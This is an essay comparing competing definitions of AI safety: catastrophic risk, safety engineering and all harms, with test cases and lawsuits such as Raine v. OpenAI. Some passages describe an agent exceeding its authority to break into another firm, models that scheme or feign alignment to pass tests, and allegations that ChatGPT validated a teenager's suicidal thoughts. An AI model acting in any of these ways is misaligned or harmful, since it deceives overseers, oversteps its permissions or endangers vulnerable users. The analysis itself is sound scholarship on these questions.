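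Speaking to Overthink, she described people from computer science, mathematics, statistics and physics, and some philosophers, who had often read the same few books. They post research on forums without peer review and build on one another's posts quickly. They have set up their own charities, think tanks and polling organisations.

This affects how much weight their agreement deserves. If fifty people who have read the same five books each put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent, they have not made fifty independent estimates. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a similar worry from the study, that the community relies on trust and reputation and risks becoming an intellectual monoculture. It proposes that researchers should have to document and share their work so that outsiders can challenge it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* is more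 balanced, suggesting that by building their own institutions these researchers escaped academia's drawbacks and perhaps lost some of its strengths.

The study can't show that the community is unusually closed, because Ahmed and colleagues deliberately didn't examine parallel communities. Researchers on algorithmic bias may also read the same books as one another and cite their friends. In fact, the editors of the journal issue that published the study told Hendrix that they had gathered papers about power that were hard to publish elsewhere, and that the contributors had peer-reviewed one another's work. A close-knit group can still be right, but the study gives outsiders another reason to check the arguments for themselves.

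### Christiano's post and Casper's reply

A few weeks after ChatGPT's release, Christiano published a short post called "AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications", which defined alignment as the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designer wants. Whether a chatbot should write sexual stories or give political opinions is a question about what the designer ought to want. If researchers solved the technical problem, he wrote, different companies could answer that question differently, customers could choose between them, and governments could set limits. He didn't think it was his role as an alignment researcher to take sides, and he wanted to influence only whether companies would release systems with a significant risk of killing everyone.

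Christiano thought current chatbots were useful for alignment experiments because they often do things their designers didn't want. But he worried that companies would use alignment techniques to make "extremely conservative and inoffensive" products. People who found these products annoying might then decide that alignment meant inoffensiveness and oppose all of it, which could contribute to humanity losing control of AI. One reader replied that the backlash had already started, and knew of someone who had bought a computer with four expensive processors to train models without Stability AI's filtering.

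Another reader objected that AI developers didn't share his values, so an AI aligned with them wouldn't do what he wanted, while an unaligned one might. Christiano answered that people often like products made by those with different values. That holds if there are enough companies to choose from. A third reader asked what would happen if there were only a few, all with the same outlook, and pointed out that they might have enormous cultural power even without high profits. Christiano thought that someone with this fear should oppose AI development itself, and that it made little sense to hope nobody would be able to control AI.

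The computer scientist Stephen Casper soon wrote what he called "a reply but not an objection". He agreed with Christiano about the backlash but rejected the general idea that existential safety is separate from work on present systems. By present systems he meant such things as self-driving cars, search engines, AI weapons, biased decisions and the misuse of image generators. He gave three reasons for working on them:

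- Their harms matter in themselves, for the same reason that health and poverty do.
- The work produces tools for later. Making self-driving cars safe means learning to detect and handle unusual situations. Making recommendation systems good means telling what people really want from what they seem to want. Laws against discriminatory AI could also create a legal system that slows the release of dangerous AI.
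- It makes allies. People who work on present harms have often felt that the existential safety community dismisses them, and some have become its critics.

Casper thought it "overwhelmingly clear" that this dismissiveness was a bigger cause of backlash than inoffensive chatbots. His evidence was some negative press and a number of conversations over a few months, which is weaker than that phrase suggests. A commenter gave the opposite advice, arguing that the people building AI regard many researchers on present harms as "annoying scolds", so anyone who wants to influence the builders should keep a distance from those researchers. Both pieces of advice depend on whose goodwill matters more, but neither writer had measured goodwill in either group.

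Christiano shows that a technique is different from the purposes people use it for. A company can use human feedback to make a chatbot prim or rude, so anger about the primness is no reason to reject the technique. This holds whatever one thinks about extinction. Casper argues plausibly that work on present systems can help with future ones, but each project has to be judged separately. For example, a carmaker's method for spotting unusual situations might carry over to a superintelligence, or it might work only if the superintelligence isn't trying to look normal.

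So the two positions are compatible, since one can reserve a name for catastrophe and still learn from present-day systems such as cars. People had combined them before. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) set aside most harms short of existential ones, but considered it an advantage that many principles of existential safety have present-day analogues.

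### Other names

If the public takes "AI safety" to mean stopping AI from using rude words, people worried about extinction can argue for their own meaning of the phrase or use a different one, and they have already tried several others.

"AGI safety" limits the subject to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means roughly a machine that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. Ngo put the phrase in his title, and Google DeepMind has a team named after it. The phrase leaves out self-driving cars, but its scope depends on how AGI is defined. Ahmed told Overthink that there are competing definitions, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, uses one about outperforming humans at economically valuable tasks. A system could meet that definition without resembling Bostrom's paperclip maker.

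Some people close to MIRI dislike the term "safety" because it suggests that a harmless but useless machine would be a success. "Alignment" avoids that suggestion and names a technical problem. These people want AI to bring about a very good future and are prepared to take risks for it. Yudkowsky has said that he would settle for a powerful AI with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, a level of risk that an aircraft engineer would not call safe.

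But the meaning of "alignment" broadened too. OpenAI used the word for InstructGPT, which was mainly a better product. Others extended it towards ethics in general. *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* argues that making AI development ethical is a different goal. A commenter there, who had defended the wider meaning partly on historical grounds, admitted that he seemed to have lost the argument. He had started using "AI safety" and "AI x-safety" interchangeably.

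The "x" stands for "existential". Critch and Krueger use the name "existential safety", which limits the subject by the size of the harm and so covers a catastrophe from any kind of AI. It is probably the most accurate of these names, but it needs explaining because many people take "existential" to mean only extinction. The word also covers a future in which humans survive but have no say over what happens.

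"AI notkilleveryoneism" spread on Twitter after the meanings of the other names had started to shift, and Yudkowsky adopted it. It began as something of a joke, but its ugliness is useful because companies are unlikely to advertise a swearing filter under that name, and governments are unlikely to name an institute after it.

### The test cases

People who hold this view leave the car crash, the slur and the hiring model out of AI safety because each harm is limited in size, and people can notice it and correct it afterwards. They may still think these harms are important. They leave out the case of the suicidal teenager for the same reasons. They would probably call it a matter of product safety or mental health, but they would have to accept that most people would simply call it safety.

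On this view, the agent's break-in counts as an AI safety problem because of what it may lead to. It may do the other firm little damage, but an agent that exceeds its authority to finish a task is doing on a small scale what Ngo and Yudkowsky fear on a large one. The theft of a model's weights counts only if the model can do something catastrophic.

The pathogen case is difficult to classify. A pandemic could kill millions, so it belongs on CAIS's list. It fits MIRI's main worry less well, because the machine has only answered a question and hasn't taken control of anything. It also isn't necessarily a failure of alignment in Christiano's sense. If the designers wanted a chatbot that helps everyone and never thought about pathogens, a chatbot that helps the novice is doing what they wanted, so researchers could solve alignment completely and still have this problem.

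Refusal training or a content filter stops the novice, and the same tools stop a racist joke. So someone who thinks AI safety is about catastrophe can't also say that content filtering is never AI safety.

The sensible response is to classify the work by the harm it prevents rather than the tool it uses. A padlock counts as biosecurity when it secures a freezer full of viruses, but not when it secures a bicycle. Similarly, a filter that blocks pathogen instructions is AI safety and one that blocks slurs is content moderation, even if the same team maintains both and they use the same model.

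The two filters have to meet different standards. A filter that misses one slur in a hundred is doing fairly well. But if a filter misses one pathogen question in a hundred, and a novice asks in a hundred different ways, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent. Real attempts aren't independent, since the company may ban the novice after the third try, or the novice may learn from each refusal. Because one success could be enough, it may be worth refusing some harmless biology students, though it would be absurd to refuse them to prevent a slur. Anyone worried about the pathogen also has to worry about theft of the model's weights, because a thief can run the model without the filter.

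## The view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering

People who hold the catastrophic view sort problems mainly by how large the harm could be. Safety engineers also ask how likely the harm is, who bears the risk and whether those people would accept it. They asked these questions about aircraft, reactors and chemical plants long before chatbots, and some of them think AI needs no separate idea of safety. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Engineers have defined safety in much the same way since the 1970s.

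### Acceptable risk

Engineers traditionally define harm as damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. Damage to health includes severe psychological injury, such as trauma. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a tank of chlorine. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

Habli writes "unacceptable risk" because complex technologies are rarely safe in an absolute sense. A nuclear plant, for example, always has some chance of a spill. British regulation follows the principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever is responsible for the plant has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly out of proportion to the improvement.

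Deciding how much risk is acceptable is partly a value judgement, so measurement alone can't settle it. Habli thinks the people affected, or representatives they trust, should take part in that decision. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, considers the car industry's standard, the "absence of unreasonable risk", too low. In his view, it means only that a car isn't dangerous enough to recall. He compares it to calling food non-toxic, when people want food that is edible.

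*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how engineers usually proceed. They start with the system and the setting where people will use it, and list the hazards. They remove the hazards they can, and make the others less likely or less severe. They record the remaining risk, and whoever is responsible for it either accepts it or pays for more work.

### One chatbot in a toy and in a laboratory

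Suppose a company puts the same chatbot, with the same weights, into a talking bear for five-year-olds and a help service for research chemists, and that one answer in a million leads somebody to injure themselves. If 100,000 children each ask the bear ten questions a day, about one child a day will injure themselves. If fifty chemists each ask the service twenty questions a day, one chemist will do so roughly every three years.

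These numbers are invented, and in practice the two rates would not be equal, since chemists are more likely to do something dangerous with an answer. But the chemists also have training and a fume cupboard, and they know they work with dangerous substances, while the child may be alone in the bathroom with the cleaning products.

The remedies differ too. The bear's makers can stop it from discussing chemicals at all, and children lose very little. In the laboratory, a refusal can be a hazard, because a chemist who asks whether two substances give off a poisonous gas and gets no answer may mix them anyway. A wrong boiling point, harmless from the bear, could also start a fire in the laboratory.

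Nobody can judge whether a chatbot is safe without knowing where people will use it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, likewise argues that in regulation, acceptable levels of risk have to reflect the harms of each sector, and that setting them requires a defined use.

This is awkward for companies that sell one model for every purpose. Habli says these companies often deliberately avoid specifying what the model is for. The firms that build products on it, like the makers of the bear, know the purpose but usually can't examine the model and its training data well enough to estimate the risk. Neither the model's seller nor the product's maker has all the information a hazard analysis needs.

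### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965. Engineers start writing the safety case when they begin designing the system and keep revising it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues explain that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash during tests.

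People who worry about catastrophe have adopted this vocabulary. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the leading companies' policies as ways of keeping risks at "an acceptable level".

Feakins and colleagues welcome the borrowing from safety engineering but think much of the method was lost. Most safety cases for advanced AI are written once the model is finished and rest on tests that found nothing dangerous. They include less about earlier choices, such as what to leave out of the training data.

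Some of these safety cases also consider only catastrophes. One influential framework sets the threshold at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal is a hazard only if it could do that much damage. In ordinary engineering, it is a hazard even if the possible harm is smaller, and the size of that harm affects how much effort to spend on it. This is a good objection to defining safety by a threshold, though a team with limited time may still decide to work on the largest harms first.

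In their own example, refusal training is one safeguard among several, much like the guard on a circular saw. A model may be able to help with chemical or biological weapons because its training data covered the relevant science, and there is too much data for developers to remove all of that material. They can use human feedback to train the model to refuse, but this works imperfectly. Training it to reason about safety rules before answering then reduces the risk further. The human feedback may also have made the model more inclined to flatter its users, and somebody has to decide whether to accept that.

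### How the word has spread

The psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" in 2016 for the way words about harm gradually come to cover more. In the 1970s "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a more powerful child. The word has since come to include milder acts, such as unrepeated or unintended ones, and new kinds of behaviour, such as adults shunning a colleague at work.

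Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the meaning of "safety" has also broadened from the engineers' definition. They say it has spread sideways to injustice, such as biased hiring systems and damage to democracy, and to existential risk, and downwards to emotional wellbeing. For example, some researchers want safety tests for chatbots to cover offensive language and sexual content because of their possible effects on mental wellbeing. This is one way content moderation becomes part of AI safety.

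Fearnley and Habli attribute much of this to the technology itself. A chatbot that talks to millions of people and adapts to each of them can affect their moods in ways that a traditional machine, such as a lathe, cannot.

They see two benefits. People who manage risks now consider more of the ways AI can do harm, and notice how one risk affects another. Developers also have to state in their safety cases which harms they mean, which makes the arguments clearer, although they need to do this only because the word "safety" no longer identifies the harms.

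The main drawback Fearnley and Habli describe is conflict within the field, partly over how broad its scope has become. After the British government's AI safety summit in 2023, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the American agency for workplace safety also having to prevent discrimination and retrain laid-off workers. Some researchers who work on present systems also dislike being associated with movements concerned about extinction. Fearnley and Habli also mention "safetywashing", in which a company presents general improvements in a model as progress on safety.

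They decline to call the spread progress or regress. They say the word becomes useless in practice if everything is a safety issue, but that the traditional definition may miss real harms from AI. They ask people to state which meaning they are using. Engineers haven't settled which harms to cover either. Habli and McDermid (2024) asked whether their profession could realistically take on the intangible harms of AI.

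Extinction fits this account less well than injustice does. An AI that kills everyone is a new hazard, but the harm is to human health, which engineers have always counted. Fearnley and Habli call existential risk a new category because it also includes people losing their agency and their ability to create a worthwhile future. That is a good reason if humanity survives without any power, but not if everyone dies.

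### What researchers publish

Fearnley and Habli's quotations show that people use "safety" in these ways, but not how often. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, counted papers. They searched the databases Web of Science and Scopus for research on AI or machine learning whose title, abstract or keywords contained a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 after removing papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't express a need for safe AI, or applied only to one narrow field.

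They sorted these papers into eight groups by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled or corrupted data that leads a system to make mistakes. The next largest dealt with the difficulty of monitoring what a system does. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", included mathematical work on machines that alter themselves, and some papers on human extinction.

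Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety research naturally extends older safety engineering. Work on noisy data, for instance, resembles the work that makes aircraft reliable. They worry that tying AI safety to extinction shuts out researchers with other motives, misleads the public, and may lead people who doubt predictions of extinction to resist safety measures in general. They still consider existential risk an important subject.

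The search method partly determined the result. A search for "robust" machine learning will find many papers about noisy data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out web forums, which contain much of the writing about extinction, and most papers without peer review. But their rule against narrow applications probably biased the result the other way, by removing papers on particular cars or medical devices.

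The search also dates from 1 November 2023, so it misses nearly three years of research. The results still show that a lot of published work on making AI safe has little to do with extinction, but they can't show whether that work deserves the name "AI safety" more than the rest.

### Faults outside the software

The engineering view also affects where people look for the cause of a failure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper with the cleaning robot, sorted accidents by what went wrong in the system's design. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three of the 2016 paper's problems with failures of real products.

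In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software failed to identify her, much like in the first of the seven test cases. But Uber was using public roads to collect data for unfinished software, so the software's mistakes were predictable. The driver, who was there to deal with them, was looking at a phone. Managers could check afterwards how drivers had behaved but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture".

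In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the car's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden Autopilot but didn't, having come to rely on it too much.

Raji and Dobbe's medical example is IBM's Watson. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy laws blocked access to patients' records, so Watson learned from guidelines and journal articles instead. Then regulators approved a very effective new drug after results from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors' guidelines for lung cancer changed, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The programme closed before any doctor trusted the system enough to use it on patients.

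Raji and Dobbe conclude that AI systems fail because of the people and organisations around them as well as their design, and that "accident" should mean more than a departure from the designer's intent. They chose their cases to match the three problems, so the cases can't show how common such failures are. The two crashes are still strong evidence, because official investigators found the causes largely outside the software.

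*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) applies similar reasoning to misuse. Its example is phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the harm is in the linked page, which the model never sees. So a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

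They say much the same about biological weapons, because most of the questions a terrorist would need to ask are about ordinary laboratory work. Disinformation doesn't require false statements, because a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context later.

Content filters judge messages one at a time. A filter that sees only the text has to let some phishing emails through or block some innocent ones, and probably does both. Someone reviewing an account can see hundreds of requests together, and perhaps an attack that followed. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse placed outside the model. Email scanners, for example, can catch phishing whoever wrote it.

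They make exceptions for sexual images of children, which are wrong however they are used, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They also say their argument is weaker for accidents, bias and toxic language. If a model produces a slur, for instance, there is no later stage at which to catch the harm.

*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replies that sometimes it makes sense to change the model, and sometimes the system or setting around it. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider it useless to train models to refuse. A better reason to qualify their argument is that models now often act as agents. An agent that builds the fake login page, writes the email and sends it has seen most of the context that a chatbot lacked in 2024.

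### Systems with goals of their own

The most serious objection to the engineering view is that an advanced AI, unlike a bridge, might deliberately cause a failure or behave better while it is being inspected. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* accepts some of the engineers' methods but points out that software safety engineering assumes a control structure that people explicitly programmed, whereas most of a chatbot's behaviour comes from training.

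*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that when a bridge or a plane fails, the harm is limited and passive. It compares an AI that seeks power to an engineered virus that could kill almost everyone if it escaped. A building that stores such a virus should survive a nuclear attack, a standard that bridges don't have to meet. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker think that with general AI "you only have one chance to succeed".

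Feakins and colleagues reply by applying the method to this problem. They treat deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, as a hazardous event like any other. Their sample safety case starts from the claim that the system won't lead to a catastrophe, and requires evidence from the model's development, release and later monitoring. They mention that OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method reduced scheming, meaning covert pursuit of other goals, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. The developer would have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

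This shows that a safety case can include the problem, and that engineers don't have to wait for a disaster, since they use hazard analysis to try to anticipate one. But there may be no way to supply good enough evidence, because a deceptive model might do well on the tests that produced the 1 per cent figure. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of their field's quantitative methods to struggle with advanced AI.

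The usual calculation of risk, probability times severity, also fails when the harm is extinction. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of extinction seems to be infinite, so even a tiny probability makes the risk infinite. They suggest that the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable" eases this difficulty. But if the possible loss is infinite, no precaution is out of proportion to it, and a developer could never stop adding more. Somebody would still have to decide how small a chance of extinction is acceptable, and on whose behalf. Habli's demand that the people affected take part in such decisions is hard to meet when everyone on Earth is affected.

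A more practical difficulty is deciding what an agent should do when something goes wrong. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of research on testing agents, finds that designers often haven't specified when an agent should stop or hand over to a person, at least not in a way that still works when its goals are unclear or it is under attack. A self-driving car can pull over, but it is less obvious how an agent can stop safely when it is halfway through moving a company's files.

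### The test cases

The car crash is the standard case on this view, and the investigation would cover the company as well as the software.

The case of the suicidal teenager also belongs to AI safety, because a death is harm to health even when words caused it. To an engineer, a filter or refusal training that makes such a death less likely is a safety measure in the ordinary sense.

On this view, a chatbot writing a racial slur is normally not a safety problem, because the harm is too mild. But an engineer would still consider where the chatbot is used. If a chatbot in a talking toy bear abused a child every day, the psychological injury might be severe enough to count as a safety problem.

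The hiring model falls outside the engineering conception of AI safety because being marked down unfairly is an injustice, not an injury to health, property or the environment. Habli thinks safety work should still consider such harms where relevant, whichever field they belong to. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that the engineering conception excludes work that reduces harm without engineering methods.

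The agent's break-in is an accident from its operators' point of view, since they didn't intend it. It counts as a safety failure if it damages the other firm's property, and probably as a near miss if it doesn't.

The pathogen case is harder to classify, because Habli calls malicious harm a security event. Yet Feakins and colleagues, including Habli, cover help with biological weapons in their sample safety case. The boundary is also unclear in research on agents. Of the 61 safety papers in *Beyond Component Testing*, 23 dealt with hazards and failures, 29 with attacks, and 9 with both. The survey groups them under one heading because an attacker's hidden instruction can make an agent that controls machinery cause a physical accident.

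Theft of a model's weights is a security event, and it matters to safety engineers mainly because it undoes the safeguards that the safety case relied on.

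## The view that AI safety covers every harm from AI

Both narrower views leave out the hiring model that marks down women. Its harm is too small for the catastrophic view, and unfairness doesn't count as an injury on the engineering view. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to include it, and they define AI safety as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems, whatever the size of the harm or the method used.

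They use "development" to include harms that happen before anyone uses the system, such as harms to the workers who process a model's training data and environmental damage from training it. They also reproduce a list by Weidinger and colleagues (2023), which gives an idea of how large the field would be. Besides overreliance on chatbots, the list includes biased treatment of social groups, hateful content, misinformation, leaks of private data, automation that worsens inequality, and damage to the environment.

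Fearnley and Habli described the spread of the word "safety" as concept creep but declined to say whether it was progress. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think it is progress.

### Whether people already accept it

Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect many AI safety researchers to agree with their definition, but object that these researchers apply a narrower concept than the one they profess. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, defines the field as preventing "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences", but then describes it as particularly concerned with existential risks. Hendrycks and colleagues defined safety research in machine learning as making the technology more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks are roughly catastrophic ones. In a 2022 guide to the field, the researcher Samuel Bowman used "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably,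 though he admitted that the first phrase is vague enough to allow other readings.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini rely mostly on definitions and mission statements like these, which are weak evidence of the concept people apply. The grant applications that funders reject would be better evidence. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh counted published papers and found that many had little to do with extinction, which suggests that researchers' work may already be broader than some of the mission statements.

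### Two purposes and three communities

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which meaning of "AI safety" would be most useful, a method philosophers call conceptual engineering. They think a good concept of AI safety should explain why the typical research in the field belongs together and should help to reduce harm from AI.

AI safety research includes philosophical papers about whether any intelligent agent would have reasons to seek power, and technical papers about detecting unusual inputs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say these are connected by their aim of preventing harm from AI. They argue that a focus on preventing catastrophe connects the papers less well, because most technical research consists of experiments on existing models, and the methods are much the same whether the harm is large or small. A shared engineering approach doesn't connect them either, because engineering methods are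 poorly suited to the question about power.

They add that a narrow concept can hide common causes. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because its training text contained both. This is a good reason for people who work on one problem to know about the other, but it doesn't show that both problems need the same remedy.

A shared aim is also a fairly weak reason to group different kinds of research under one name. By the same reasoning, "car safety" would cover all research that reduces harm from cars, including research on exhaust fumes, traffic noise and the use of cars in crimes. People who study exhaust fumes don't usually say they work on car safety, and this doesn't seem to cause any problems.

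For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first funds whichever projects it expects to prevent the most harm from AI, and the experts who advise politicians are those who know the most about preventing it. The second does the same but considers only catastrophic harms from future systems. The third considers any harm but accepts only engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the first community would prevent the most harm, because the other two communities' restrictions exclude some good projects and knowledgeable people.

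Harding and Kirk-Giannini also describe how the community that considers only catastrophes might treat research on current systems. It would count an experiment on today's chatbots as safety research only if the results will also apply to more capable systems. Researchers who already worry about catastrophe are the most likely to make that claim in their papers, so two teams could do the same experiment and only one might count as safety researchers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also fear that companies could talk about future catastrophes while resisting effective regulation.

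They draw several practical conclusions:

- Research on social harms and research on catastrophic harms should appear at the same conferences and in the same journals.
- People who study offensive chatbots should follow research on interpretability, and people who study deceptive AI should use what others have learned about misinformation.
- Funders of AI safety should be open to proposals that don't mention extinction.
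- AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini present these as common sense and cite a similar earlier proposal, a 2023 *Science* article by Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson. Weidinger and colleagues also wanted to bring together researchers who study ethical harms and those who study extreme risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote their claim that generative AI is "forcing a collapse" of the barriers between the two groups. Weidinger and colleagues propose a "sociotechnical" approach to evaluating AI systems, which considers each system together with the people and institutions around it. But they took this approach from safety engineering, so Harding and Kirk-Giannini count them as supporters of the engineering conception. People can evidently agree that the two groups should work together without agreeing on what AI safety is.

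### Specialists and politicians

The unrestricted community does at least as well as the others almost by definition, because it can choose any project on the list, while they have to choose from part of it. The project that would prevent the most harm out of the whole list would prevent at least as much as the best project about catastrophe.

In practice, the community also has to recognise the best project. Suppose a funder can afford only one. Specialists in catastrophe can reliably find the best project in their field, which would prevent 10 units of harm. The whole list contains a project that would prevent 12 units and another that looks just as good but would prevent only 2. If generalists can't tell these two apart and pick one at random, they will prevent 7 units on average, so the specialists will do better despite having fewer projects to choose from.

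I use invented numbers here because no one has real ones. There is no agreed way to compare slightly fairer hiring with a slightly smaller chance of extinction.

Most fields deal with this difficulty by specialising. Heart surgeons and skin doctors both practise medicine, but a hospital doesn't put them in one team. An AI company could likewise accept the broad definition and still keep one team for biased outputs and another for loss of control. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right that the teams should learn from each other, but they might do much of that through shared conferences and journals, without merging.

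They consider the worry that work on catastrophe would suffer in the unrestricted community. They answer that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect it wouldn't. Christiano would probably expect the opposite, given his estimate of the risk of catastrophe. People can therefore accept the broad definition and still disagree about how to spend almost all of the money.

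The comparison also leaves out politics, except for the question of which experts politicians consult. A legislator might support a law against helping people make pathogens but oppose any rule about offensive jokes. If she hears both described as AI safety, she may come to distrust the whole subject. The broad meaning could also win support from people who care about discrimination but have no interest in superintelligence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge concepts partly by how much harm they help prevent, so by their own standard they should count both effects.

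Victor Wang, writing for Tech Policy Press, suggests that people may not need a single definition. He calls AI safety a "boundary object", an idea that different groups understand loosely enough to work together without agreeing on the details. He mentions that around the time of the 2023 British summit, Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, spoke about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes and asked, "is that not existential for her?" A loose understanding can hold a coalition together for a while, but it is less useful for writing a law or dividing a budget.

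### Who decides what is harmful

In a footnote, Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that people who work on AI safety take for granted that the outcomes they try to prevent are harmful, and that people can measure whether those outcomes occur. Research that questions these assumptions often falls outside the field. The assumptions are reasonable for car crashes, but arguments about what a chatbot may say are often about whether there is any harm. If a chatbot declines to write a joke about a religion, a believer may think the refusal prevented a harm, while a comedian may think it caused one.

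Suppose a government official trains a chatbot never to mention a massacre because he sincerely believes that talking about it harms social stability. He is working on AI safety if the field includes any attempt to prevent what someone believes is harmful. If the harm has to be real, people must agree on what is harmful before they can say what belongs to the field. This second reading is much more plausible, but under it the broad definition can't settle arguments about offensive speech. Its supporters still have to answer the question in the title of Lazar and Nelson's article, "AI safety on whose terms?"

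Tasioulas's complaint that safety had come to include "pretty much all values under the sun" also applies to the broad conception. This matters partly because people need separate words for different values to weigh them against each other.

A dispute about a mass shooting illustrates the problem. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had closed the shooter's first ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). Relatives of the victims and others are suing OpenAI, saying it should have alerted the authorities when its system flagged conversations about gun violence. OpenAI replies that the case didn't meet its threshold for doing so. A lower threshold might save lives, but it would also send the police to some people who were only writing crime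 fiction. On the broad conception, a loss of privacy is also a safety problem, so people can't describe this as a choice between safety and privacy, and they need other words to say what they disagree about.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini can reply that their definition doesn't include all values. Suppose an AI system decides who receives welfare benefits and never makes a mistake. Claimants may still object that nobody they elected chose the system, or that they can't understand its decisions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would say that these objections concern legitimacy and transparency, which can matter even where nobody suffers harm. Their definition also mostly leaves out work on justice for people AI has already harmed, and work on using AI to improve people's lives.

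This boundary is not very firm, though. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that research on the private concentration of power clearly belongs to AI safety, but that much work on power and legitimacy does not. They may mean that preventing a monopoly is safety work, while asking what makes power legitimate is not. But a claimant who can't challenge a decision might say that being unable to challenge it is itself a harm. People can bring almost any value into AI safety by describing its absence as a harm. Tasioulas's phrase exaggerates what the definition includes, but it may be a fair prediction of how people would use the definition.

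### Raine v. OpenAI

Suicide is a better example for the broad conception than offensive jokes, because everyone agrees that a teenager's death is a harm. Adam Raine, a Californian, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to a summary of the case by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16.

His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later that year. They allege that ChatGPT went from helping their son with homework to being his "suicide coach", and helped him plan his death. Courthouse News quotes them as claiming that the chatbot "was functioning exactly as designed" when it validated his self-destructive thoughts. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their allegation that OpenAI had the technology to stop such conversations and used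 it to block requests for copyrighted material.

OpenAI denies the allegations. In its response, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it attributes the harm at least in part to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT.

The court has so far dealt mainly with procedure, so the Raines' account of what ChatGPT did to their son remains an allegation. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy joined the Raines' case with eleven other suits against OpenAI and paused them all until a trial judge took over. OpenAI had supported this and the Raines had opposed it. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman by 1 December, and the two sides still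 disagreed about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

The distinction between a product and a service matters because the makers of a defective product can be liable even if they were careful. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, a 2026 law journal post, explains that the Raines argue ChatGPT is a defective product. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service.

A related dispute is whether these cases are about speech at all. Infobae reports that in the Tumbler Ridge litigation, OpenAI argues that the American constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech. The lawyers who asked the Superior Court of California to join the suits say the problem is ChatGPT's design, and object to its memory for intimate details, human-like manner, flattery and constant availability. A court accepted a similar approach in an earlier case against the chatbot company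 Character.AI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features, and it was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

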